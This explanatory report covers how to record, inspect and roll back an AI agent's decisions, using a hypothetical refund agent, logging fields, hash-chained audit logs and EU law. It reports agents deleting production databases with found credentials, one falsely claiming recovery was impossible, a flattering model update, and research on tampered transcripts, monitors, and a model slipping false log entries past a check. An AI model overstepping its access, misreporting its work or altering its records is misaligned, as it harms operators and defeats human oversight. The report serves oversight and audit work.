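# Inspecting and undoing an AI system's past decisions

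## What it means to inspect and undo an AI system's past decisions

Inspecting an AI system's past decisions means using records made at the time to find which decisions were wrong and why the system made them. Undoing the wrong ones means repairing their effects as far as possible and changing the system so that it stops repeating them. Aviation and healthcare have formal procedures of this kind for accidents and near-misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a similar approach for AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools.

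An AI agent can do a lot before anyone checks its work. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored beside it. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent deleted both with a single request to the firm's cloud provider, and a 30-hour outage followed. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It was working on an unrelated problem, found an access token on the user's machine and used it.

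A person could in principle have approved that request first. But according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, as agents carry out longer chains of action, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". The report recommends matching human approval to the risk and reversibility of the action, and adding monitoring and review in batches. Much oversight therefore happens afterwards. Developers also have their own incidents to review. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

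### A refund agent and its parts

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle refund requests. Customers who ask within 30 days of delivery get their money back, and later requests should go to a member of staff. The agent decides a million requests a month, or about 23 a minute. Lately it has begun to approve some refunds wrongly. A clerk reconciling the accounts noticed one, £85 for a coffee grinder delivered 47 days before the customer wrote in. Nobody at the shop knows how many others there are, or what changed.

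The agent is built around a model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot pay anybody on its own. The software around it, the *harness*, gives the model its context (the shop's instructions, the customer's message and any other input), carries out its requests and stores the agent's state between steps. Ezell and colleagues call the harness "scaffolding". Each request to outside software is a *tool call*, and a refund typically takes one call to look up the order and another to send the money.

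The fault could lie in any of these parts. If the harness shortened long order records and cut off the delivery date, even a model that worked correctly would approve late refunds. This is why Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats the model and the harness as a single system to test.

The *transcript* is the ordered record of one run, including its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. The reasoning the model writes before it acts or answers is its *chain of thought*. This can mislead a reviewer, even though it is the natural place to start. The Singapore report cites Anthropic research suggesting that written reasoning does not always match the reasoning behind the model's behaviour. A transcript also differs from an *outcome*, which is the state of the world after the run. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by writing "Your flight has been booked",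 but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. At the shop, a reviewer would check the payment records for the outcome.

### Approval, blocking and review

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes at least four kinds of oversight work: setting controls beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. The findings come from interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large company. What each kind of oversight can prevent depends mostly on whether it happens before, during or after the agent acts.

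Approval beforehand makes the agent wait for a person's consent. It can stop any action, even an irreversible one, but only if the person recognises the danger, and people often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably harmless. An experiment in the same article provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

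The testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic replacement of its own. Still, the decline over a session fits what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as approval fatigue, in which people who keep approving prompts stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so people seem to think more carefully about a few large questions than about many small ones.

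The other difficulty is that the shop would need about a hundred full-time staff to approve everything, at one minute per request. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that such expensive oversight can undermine the reason for having an agent at all. Requests can also come too late. If an agent asks only after it has committed an irreversible action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this "notification rather than control".

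Blocking during a run is mostly automated. It relies on a *monitor*, a classifier or model that reads transcripts or internal activity for signs of trouble. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a monitor checks each potentially harmful tool call before the harness executes it. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a call. After a refusal, the agent tries another approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and turns to a person. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes suspending only the steps that depend on a held action, so that other work can continue.

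Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the commands that the testers faced. In the earlier trials, it missed 17% of real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, though there were only 52. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, it would hold up about 4,000 of every million legitimate refunds at the shop. The wrong refunds would probably go through, because paying £85 for a coffee grinder does not look dangerous, and a monitor built this way would never receive the delivery date, which reaches the agent as the result of a tool call. Blocking works best on faults that somebody has thought of in advance. If the shop had foreseen this one, a line of ordinary code comparing two dates would have stopped it.

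People can also interrupt a run themselves. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. But interrupting requires someone to be watching the run, and nobody does that when a system issues 23 refunds a minute.

Reviewing a decision afterwards cannot prevent it, and the shop has already paid out the £85. But by then the shop has complaints, bank records and the rest of the month's decisions as evidence. A reviewer can compare thousands of refunds, which a person approving them one at a time cannot do. The comparison may reveal a fault that nobody foresaw, and the shop can then stop it from recurring.

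Mitchell and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, so people must assess an agent's operations while it runs. Their first point is a good reason to review transcripts and outcomes too. Their second is hard to rebut when an action is irreversible, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* likewise calls for real-time intervention in such cases. Reviewers also take short cuts. Some developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Later review suits the refund agent because each mistake is small and the shop can recover much of the money, but on its own it would have been a poor defence for PocketOS.

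### What people can roll back

*Rollback* means returning something to an earlier state, and a *checkpoint* is the saved state it returns to. For an agent, rollback can apply to three separate things: its context and memory, the world it has acted on, and the model itself.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish context from memory in *Revisable by Design*. An agent's context is data, so an operator can always roll it back by cutting off everything after a chosen point. Memory takes more care because notes that the harness keeps between runs survive such a cut. If the refund agent had saved a note that the manager now allows 60 days, deleting yesterday's conversation would leave the note in place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to build checkpoints for memory and to validate new information before it enters long-term storage.

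Zhai and colleagues point out that no improvement in an agent's planning will unsend a delivered email. How much anyone can reverse depends on the kind of action, which a later section covers, and on what others arranged beforehand. PocketOS was lucky that its cloud provider, Railway, keeps offsite backups for disasters and recovered all the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that its programming interface carried out deletions immediately, with no undo, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse them. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

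An agent that causes damage may be a poor judge of what can be repaired. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes how an agent made by the software company Replit deleted user Jason Lemkin's production database, then told him a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered his data. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to depend on controls outside the agent, because the error that caused the harm can also interfere with the repair.

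In Claude Code, one kind of rollback can happen without the other. Users can restore the conversation, the code, or both, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that restoring the code does not reverse changes made by shell commands. If a user rewinds the conversation past such a command, the agent's context has no record of the change, even though it is still on the disk.

Rolling back the model means putting an earlier version into service. A fault in the model can affect every run. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues use this case to show how one flaw in development can produce a whole class of incidents. They note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. Withholding a model differs from rolling one back because there is no deployed version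 to withdraw, as when OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

None of these rollbacks can replace another. Charging back the £85 doesn't stop the agent from making the same mistake tomorrow. Restoring last month's model leaves the money with the customers, and a bad note in memory can lead the older model to make the same mistake.

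### One bad refund and a pattern

Before choosing among these remedies, the shop needs to know whether the coffee grinder refund was an isolated mistake. A *decision pattern* is an agent's tendency to decide a certain way, at a certain rate, on requests of a certain kind. One bad refund shows little more than that the rate is above zero. Suppose 20,000 of the month's requests arrive late. The clerk could have come across the grinder refund whether the agent wrongly approved one in a thousand of them, making 20 bad refunds, or one in four, making 5,000.

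Agents also vary between runs, so the same request might succeed one day and fail the next. Or the grinder decision may have had its own cause, such as an order lookup that failed once that evening. A few correct decisions are also weak evidence. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of trials has a roughly 42% chance (0.75³) of passing three in a row. A manager who submits three late requests and gets three correct answers could easily be testing an agent that is wrong one time in four.

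In some bad patterns, each decision looks fine by itself. If the agent sent borderline requests to staff more often when the customer wrote in poor English, every referral would be defensible, and the shop could detect the pattern only by comparing referral rates. To say that the agent has *begun* to err, the shop also needs to know the earlier rate.

### The order of the work

While the agent is running, the shop records the transcript of each request, the versions of the model and harness that handled it, and the payment that followed. It then has to use those records to find the bad refunds among a million decisions, too many for anyone to read through. Next it establishes what in the instructions, the order data, the harness or the model led to the approvals. It then undoes the effects where it can and corrects the cause. Finally, it tests whether late requests now go to staff, whether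 customers with a valid claim still get paid, and whether its procedures would catch the next fault.

In practice the steps overlap. It would be sensible for the shop to start sending every late request to staff on the day the clerk found the grinder, long before anyone could explain it. But undoing too early also has risks. If the clerk charged back every late refund, that would include refunds staff had agreed to as exceptions. And if an engineer restored the agent's memory to last month's checkpoint without first saving a copy of the current memory, the note that caused the trouble might be lost before anyone had read it.

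## What to record while the system is working

The clerk has found one bad refund, and what the shop can do about it depends on what its software saved at the time. To establish what happened, the shop needs a record of what the agent did, when it did it and what permission it had. To replay the decision by running the model again from the same point, it needs every input the model received. To undo the refund, it needs to know what the agent changed and what was there before.

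### Establishing what happened

A basic log needs only a few named fields. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, lists the time, the type of operation, the stated reason, the outcome, and identifiers for the agent, the session and the chain of related events. It also warns against logging only errors. Such a log would have missed the grinder refund, which the payment system processed without error.

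Agent logs often lack timestamps and approvals. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study in which researchers ran existing agent logs through a monitor that checks rules about sequences of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The monitor caught most attacks, but because it lacked this information, it also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

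The shop would have the same trouble without a record of who authorised each payment, because exceptions that staff had agreed to would look just like the agent's mistakes. Each action also needs a timestamp, since a note that entered the agent's memory at 11:00 cannot explain a refund at 10:42. The record should also identify the credential the agent used, since the agent may have found it on its own, as happened at PocketOS.

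Shah and Kathrotia point out that an agent that retries a step, or resumes after a crash, may execute the same approval several times. They recommend keeping a count of the executions outside the agent's context. They also want the harness to write the records, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The chain of thought still belongs in the record, as evidence of what the model wrote.

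### Replaying a decision

A model's output depends on the model, its context and chance. Ezell and colleagues ask for a record of the exact version of the model and of the system around it, because one product name may cover several versions over a year. They also want developers to log the changes in each new version, including changes to the harness. If the bad refunds began the day after an update, the shop could start by checking what that update changed.

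The recorded context must be the text the model received, which may differ from what the shop thinks it sent. When a conversation grows long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which compaction kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints users had set. The shop needs to save both the original conversation and the summary. If it saved only the original, a reviewer might find the 30-day rule there and wonder why the model ignored it, when the summary had dropped the rule. Nobody could tell what was missing from the summary alone.

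Notes in memory should include their sources too. Some systems merge and tidy their notes between runs, which can remove the record of where a claim came from. For example, "A customer says the manager allows 60 days" can become "Returns accepted up to 60 days". Shah and Kathrotia report this kind of loss in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model.

An agent's output is partly random because the model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software then picks one at random using those probabilities. The *temperature* setting controls how often it picks the less likely pieces, and the *seed* is the number that starts the random process. Suppose the agent wrongly approves one late request in four. An engineer who replayed the grinder request at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely piece, might get a correct refusal every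 time and conclude that nothing was wrong.

Finally, a replay needs the results that the tools returned during the original run. If it called the live tools again, it could fetch an order record that staff have since corrected, or pay the customer a second time.

### Undoing an action

Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The earlier state is essential for undoing what the agent did. If the agent changed an order's status to "refunded", the shop can restore the old status only if it has a record of it. The shop should also record the status the agent set. If the current status differs from that one, somebody has changed it since, and restoring the old status would erase their change.

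Some actions don't replace an existing value, so there is no old value to record. The shop needs the bank's reference to reverse a payment, and the recipients and text to correct an email. Deletions are the hardest to record because the previous value is everything the agent deleted. The record can then only point to a backup, which has to be stored where the deletion request can't reach it.

### A complete record of one refund

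The table below shows an invented record of the grinder refund and, for each part, what the shop couldn't do without it.

| Field | Record of the grinder refund | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Run 48213, order 7731 | Connecting the payment to the decision behind it |
| Versions | Model 4.1, build of 2 October; harness 2.8.3 | Replaying on the right system, or linking the fault to an update |
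| Context as the model received it | Shop's instructions; customer's message of 14 October; memory note, "Returns accepted up to 60 days"; shortened order record with no delivery date | Replaying the decision from the same input |
| Originals and sources | Full order record, delivered 28 August; memory note first saved after a customer's message on 3 October | Finding what the harness cut, or where the 60 days came from |
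| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 91 | Estimating how often the agent makes this choice in service |
| Model's output | "The request is within the returns window", then a request to pay | Comparing a replay with the original decision |
| Tool calls and results | Order lookup, with the full reply; payment of £85, accepted, bank reference P-5520 | Establishing what the agent paid, replaying without live tools, and reversing the payment |
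| Time of each action | Lookup 10:42:07; payment requested 10:42:11; accepted 10:42:12 | Putting the actions in order and matching them to other events |
| Identity and authority | Refund agent, using its own credential; standing permission for refunds under £200; no exception from staff | Separating wrong refunds from those that staff allowed |
| Values replaced | Order status from "delivered" to "refunded"; total refunded from £0 to £85; no change to memory | Restoring the order |

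Two entries look suspicious. The memory note gives the wrong returns period, and the shortened order record has no delivery date. Either could have led to the approval, and the record alone won't show which one did. But the shop can now test each one, and it can start recovering the £85 before it knows the answer.

### An investigator's list and a draft standard

Ezell and colleagues chose their list by working back from possible causes, which they divide into flaws in the system, conditions of the particular use, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They then ask what would help an investigator test each explanation, and group the answers into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The agent's reasoning and outputs help test all three kinds of cause, while the user's prompt mainly helps test the conditions of use. They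 want separate logs for each component, including any filter or second model that checks the agent's work.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could make the assistant reveal confidential data when an email contained hidden instructions. They could not tell from public information whether the model had misclassified the instructions as a user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two faults may need different repairs. To determine which one occurred, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the prompts at each stage and the model's reasoning.

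Their framework does not measure how much each item helps, but Shah and Kathrotia provide some evidence. They built logging software for a harness and introduced faults into 120 runs. With full records, tracing backwards found the exact step that caused the failure in 98.3% of runs. This fell to 48.3% without the links showing where each piece of text came from, to 65.0% without the details of authority and saved states, and to 83.3% without the comparison of text before and after each rewrite. With only a log of tool calls, the figure was 16.7%.

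The 98.3% is probably an overestimate, because Shah and Kathrotia introduced the kinds of fault that they had designed the records to catch. The size of each fall also depends on their mix of faults. Even so, the poor result for tool calls alone is a warning to the shop, since such a log would omit both the memory note and the shortened order record. For a team that cannot add everything at once, Shah and Kathrotia suggest starting with tool calls, approvals and timestamps, then adding the sources of each piece of text.

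A common format would help outside investigators, and *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The task force lists the draft as an individual submission and has not adopted it as a standard. The August 2026 version expires on 19 February 2027.

The draft requires twelve fields in each record. Three identify the record, the agent and the session. Others give the agent's version, the time, the type and details of the action, its outcome, and how thoroughly other parties have verified the agent's identity. One states whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. The last two link each record to the one before it, which helps make later changes to the log detectable.

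It is a good idea to include a field showing whether each record was made before, during or after an action. For high-risk systems, Sharif requires one record before any payment and another after it. If the harness crashed in between, the shop would find the first record without the second and know to check with the bank.

But the shop could not replay or undo the grinder decision from the mandatory fields alone. The model's identity is optional, and there is no dedicated field for sampling settings or for the value an action replaced. The draft also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. The log instead stores a *hash* of each, a short code computed from the text that can confirm a saved copy is genuine but can't be used to recreate the text. Tool inputs are hashed too, so the log would show that the agent had called the payment tool, but not that it had paid £85. Sharif allows a separate,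 access-controlled store for the raw data, linked by the record's identifier, and anyone who wants to use the log as more than a timeline will need it.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets logging requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. A refund agent probably falls into neither group, but a similar agent that decided loan applications would be covered.

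The AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, the article does not specifically require the model's version, its context or its sampling settings.

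Providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to *Article 19*, activeMind.legal's copy of that part of the Act. Other law, particularly data protection law, can change that period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, according to *Record keeping*, a guide to these rules.

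None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26. Sharif's draft still gives the outdated date of August 2026. It also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12.

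Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An agent whose developer often replaces its model might soon lose this exemption. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. For some regulated products, the European Commission can limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where other product law gives equal protection.

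The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep any data the office considers necessary for checking compliance. The systems it supervises include those whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions.

Companies preparing for these dates have little official detail to work from. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. A company could well have a log that satisfies Article 12, keep it for six months, and still be unable to replay any decision from it.

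### What recording costs

Text takes little storage space. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes each, with the full text held elsewhere. If each refund request produced ten records, a million requests a month would take up about 5 gigabytes. Storing 50 kilobytes of full text per request would add 50 gigabytes a month, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Writing a record typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

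Pictures take far more space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that an agent that works by looking at a screen produces hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes of screenshots every thousand steps. At ten screenshots per request, the shop would store terabytes of screenshots every month. The model's internal activations are also bulky, and a later section discusses when they are worth saving.

Personal data is a harder problem than storage. The shop's transcripts contain names, addresses and whatever else customers choose to mention. AWS advises removing personal data before it enters the log, calling this "the only reliable place to do it". That is sensible for card numbers, which should have no bearing on whether a refund is due. But if the shop also removed names and rewrote messages, it could no longer test whether the agent treated customers differently because of their names or their English.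 Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store instead, with only hashes and identifiers in the main log. This preserves the evidence but leaves the shop with a sensitive archive to protect.

Customers may also have a legal right to have their data erased. Sharif's draft handles this by replacing the record's contents with a marker showing the time of the deletion and the reason for it. The shop could still account for the gap in its log, but it could not replay that customer's request.

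Trade secrets limit what each party can save. A shop that rents its model from a developer can record the version number, but it has no copy of the model and may never receive the raw chain of thought. If the developer withdraws that version, the shop cannot replay the decision exactly, however good its records are. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs and version details in incident reports, while developers keep the more sensitive material for investigators. For serious incidents, investigators could examine the model on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection.

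Short retention periods can cause these records to be deleted before anyone needs them. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. If the shop classed full contexts as debugging data, they could be deleted before the clerk reconciled the month's accounts. The model's developer may not have a copy either. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default.

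They recommend keeping complete logs for a standard period, and for longer when an investigation begins or when the agent does riskier work, such as handling money. Shah and Kathrotia add that a conversation should be kept as long as any memory drawn from it. Otherwise the shop might still have the note about 60 days but no way to find out who first mentioned it.

The shop could reduce most of these drawbacks by recording only a random sample of requests. Suppose it saved 1% of them, and the agent wrongly approved 5,000 of the month's 20,000 late requests. The sample would contain about 200 late requests, including about 50 bad refunds, which is enough for a fair estimate of the rate. But for the other 4,950 bad refunds, the agent's log would contain neither the context nor the authority, so the shop would struggle to separate them from exceptions that staff had allowed. If the agent made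 only 20 bad refunds that month, the sample would have an 82% chance of missing all of them (0.99²⁰).

The shop should record the text of every request, because keeping only a sample would save little and lose a lot. It could save all screenshots for a few months, then delete those from most of the runs that nobody had questioned. It should keep a random selection of these runs, because reviewers will need them to work out what was different about the bad ones.

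## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

Several people can edit the shop's computer record of the grinder refund. If the customer disputes a chargeback, or the shop blames the model's developer for the mistake, the other side will ask whether anyone has changed the record. An *audit log* is a record of events that lets someone other than the system's operator check what happened. A *tamper-evident* log lets that person detect later changes but doesn't necessarily prevent them.

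### How a hash chain works

Most tamper-evident logs rely on hashes. Sharif's draft standard computes them with SHA-256, a function that turns a text of any length into a 64-character code. Changing one digit of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

In a *hash chain*, the software computes each hash from the new record and the hash before it:

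*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ followed by *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the record, H is the hash function and *h*₀ is an agreed starting value. The third hash covers all three records because it depends on the second, which depends on the first.

SHA-256 is hard to work out by hand, so this example uses a simpler H. It puts the previous hash and the refund in pounds side by side to form one number, then returns the remainder after dividing by 997. If the starting value is 123 and the first refund is £40, the number is 12340 and the remainder is 376. The grinder refund of £85 then gives 37685, which leaves 796. A third refund of £12 gives 79612, which leaves 849.

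Later, somebody changes the £85 in the log to £35.

| Record | Original refund | Original hash | Refund after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40 | 376 | £40 | 376 |
| 2 | £85 | 796 | £35 | 746 |
| 3 | £12 | 849 | £12 | 834 |

A reviewer who recomputes the hashes gets 746 for the second record, but the log still contains 796. Replacing that one hash with 746 would only move the mismatch to the third record. The toy function would be useless in practice because anyone could find other records that leave the same remainder, a weakness SHA-256 does not have.

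A hash chain protects its newest records least. If somebody deletes the last ten, the remaining hashes still match, and only a person who already has the hash of a deleted record can tell that anything is missing.

### Anchors, signatures and write-once storage

Someone who controls the whole log can change a record and recompute every hash from that record onwards. The result is a valid chain ending in 834, with no sign that an earlier version ended in 849. A reviewer can detect the change only if they got the original final hash, 849, from outside the log.

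*Anchoring* means giving the latest hash to someone outside the operator's control. If the shop had emailed 849 to its auditor that evening, the auditor could now compare it with 834. An anchor protects only the records made before it, so a shop that anchored every midnight would leave each day's records exposed until then.

A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that others can check with a matching public key. It protects the log against an intruder who can edit it but does not have the key, though not against the shop, which could rebuild the chain and sign it again. In the March 2026 version of Sharif's draft, signatures are optional and use the agent's own key, so they would be weak evidence in a dispute about the agent.

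*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect old log entries from an intruder who takes over the logging computer. The computer uses a secret key to authenticate each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An intruder who takes over at noon cannot recover the morning's keys, so cannot forge the morning's entries. A trusted computer elsewhere has the first key and can derive all the others to check the log.

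Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that the method has limits. The intruder controls everything the computer writes from noon onwards. Cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one takes a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They add that a computer with a reliable connection should send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. The shop has such a connection, so it should do this.

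*Append-only storage* allows new records to be added but prevents changes to old ones. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the AI system's operator also runs the storage, outsiders must still trust the operator.

How much protection the shop needs depends on whom it has to convince. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for an internal audit. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor can use a timestamping service or a shared log. A public blockchain, a ledger that no single party controls, becomes worthwhile when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the cost of blockchain anchoring at $2.30 per 100,000 events, or about $230 a month for the shop's ten million records. The shop could afford that, but an agreed auditor would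 be enough for a dispute over a coffee grinder.

Their software detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history in their tests. The mathematics predicts this result, so it is mainly evidence that they built the software correctly.

### Proving that one record belongs to the log

Suppose the customer's bank asks the shop to prove that the grinder record was in the log when the shop anchored it. With a simple chain, the bank would need every later record up to the anchor to recompute the final hash, so the shop would have to hand over other customers' details.

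A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The software hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains, called the *root*. The shop anchors the root. With four records, A, B, C and D, the shop can prove that C is one of them by giving the bank C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The bank hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash, hashes the combined hash of A and B together with that result, and checks that the final hash matches the anchored root.

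That proof needs two hashes for a log of four records, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million records (about 2²⁰) therefore needs about 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted Merkle trees to logs with an untrusted keeper. For a log of 80 million events, their software could prove with 3 kilobytes of data that an event was in the log, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. An untrusted keeper could also show the bank one history and the auditor another, each with its own valid root. To detect this, their log supports a second kind of proof, which shows that today's root covers the same earlier records as yesterday's, with new ones added at the end. The keeper cannot produce this proof for the roots of two conflicting histories.

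Somebody has to ask for these proofs, though. Crosby and Wallach write that "Tamper-evidence requires auditing", because tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, works this way and covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

A chain computed from a customer's message would break if the shop later erased the message. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by chaining only hashes. They also encrypt each event's contents with a separate key, so the shop could let an auditor read three records without revealing the others.

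### Integrity, completeness, authenticity and truth

A trustworthy record needs four properties, and it can have some of them without the others. People often call a log "verified" without saying which of these they checked.

| Property | Meaning | How the shop's log could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the record since the software wrote it | Somebody changes £85 to £35 |
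| Completeness | Every relevant event has a record | The agent pays a second refund that the log omits |
| Authenticity | The record comes from the source it names | The log attributes an approval to a manager who never gave one |
| Truth | Events happened as the record describes | The log shows a payment that the bank had declined |

A hash chain tests integrity, and a signature helps establish authenticity. Neither reveals an event that the software never logged or logged falsely at the start, because the software computes the hashes from whatever it writes. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey warns that logs made with his own method "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

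In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI coding agent's harness a hash chain over its own log and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Ordinary software also loses events by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, requested a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found calls missing from 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software, for this or a similar reason. The remaining entries were all accurate, and a reader could not have told that anything was missing.

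A record can also lose its authenticity by accident. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 58 failed runs of a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the directing agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labeled the data mostly blamed one of the other agents.

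A record can also accurately preserve text that is false. For example, the shop's log may correctly show that the agent read a note allowing returns for 60 days, even if the shop never had that policy.

Completeness is the hardest property to establish from the log itself, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves why. Even if every refund in a log follows the rules, the agent could have made a forbidden refund that was never recorded, and the log would be the same. No method of reading only the log can therefore establish that every refund followed the rules. The claim is easier to disprove, because one well-documented exception is enough.

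### A recorder outside the agent's reach

The agent should not be able to edit its own log. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that developers should treat the systems that record and display transcripts as critical to security. Rein works at METR, which evaluates AI models and has found altered transcripts (see the next section). He thinks current models are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, since those in recent incidents left plenty of evidence. That is a reason to protect the logs before models get better at it.

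Shah and Kathrotia store the log where the agent cannot modify it, but they say their design cannot handle a compromised harness or a dishonest operator. Dai and colleagues therefore want a second recorder outside the harness. They examined 16 agent frameworks, mainly by having a language model read the source code, and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

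One recorder works at two points that a harness cannot avoid. It logs everything that passes between the harness and the model, as well as every program the agent starts and every file it changes. The harness cannot write to the recorder's log or reach the model by another route. Software then compares the recorder's log with the harness's own. An entry missing from the harness's log suggests an omission, and an entry found only there suggests a fabrication.

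For the strictest trial, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented entries flagged none of 84 unaltered records. In a separate test, a model that knew the rules found one way to get false entries past them. After a one-line repair, the model failed in all 50 further attempts.

Reading only the harness's log worked much less well. The best AI reader noticed 49% of altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of genuine ones. Panels of three people noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

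These trials covered tasks of seven minutes or less and assumed that whoever ran the second recorder was honest. The record of model traffic also omits the last tool result of a run if the harness never sends that result back to the model. This matters to the shop because the last result of a refund may well be the payment.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a recorder that would cover payments. A separate component has to sign every agent request that needs a credential, and it records each request as it signs or refuses it. It also includes the latest hash of its log with each signed request, so the payment company would receive an anchor with every refund. The component sends a regular signal while it is running, so if an administrator switched it off, the signal would stop and leave a visible gap. The record of actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, still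 depends on the harness's own report.

### Comparison with independent records

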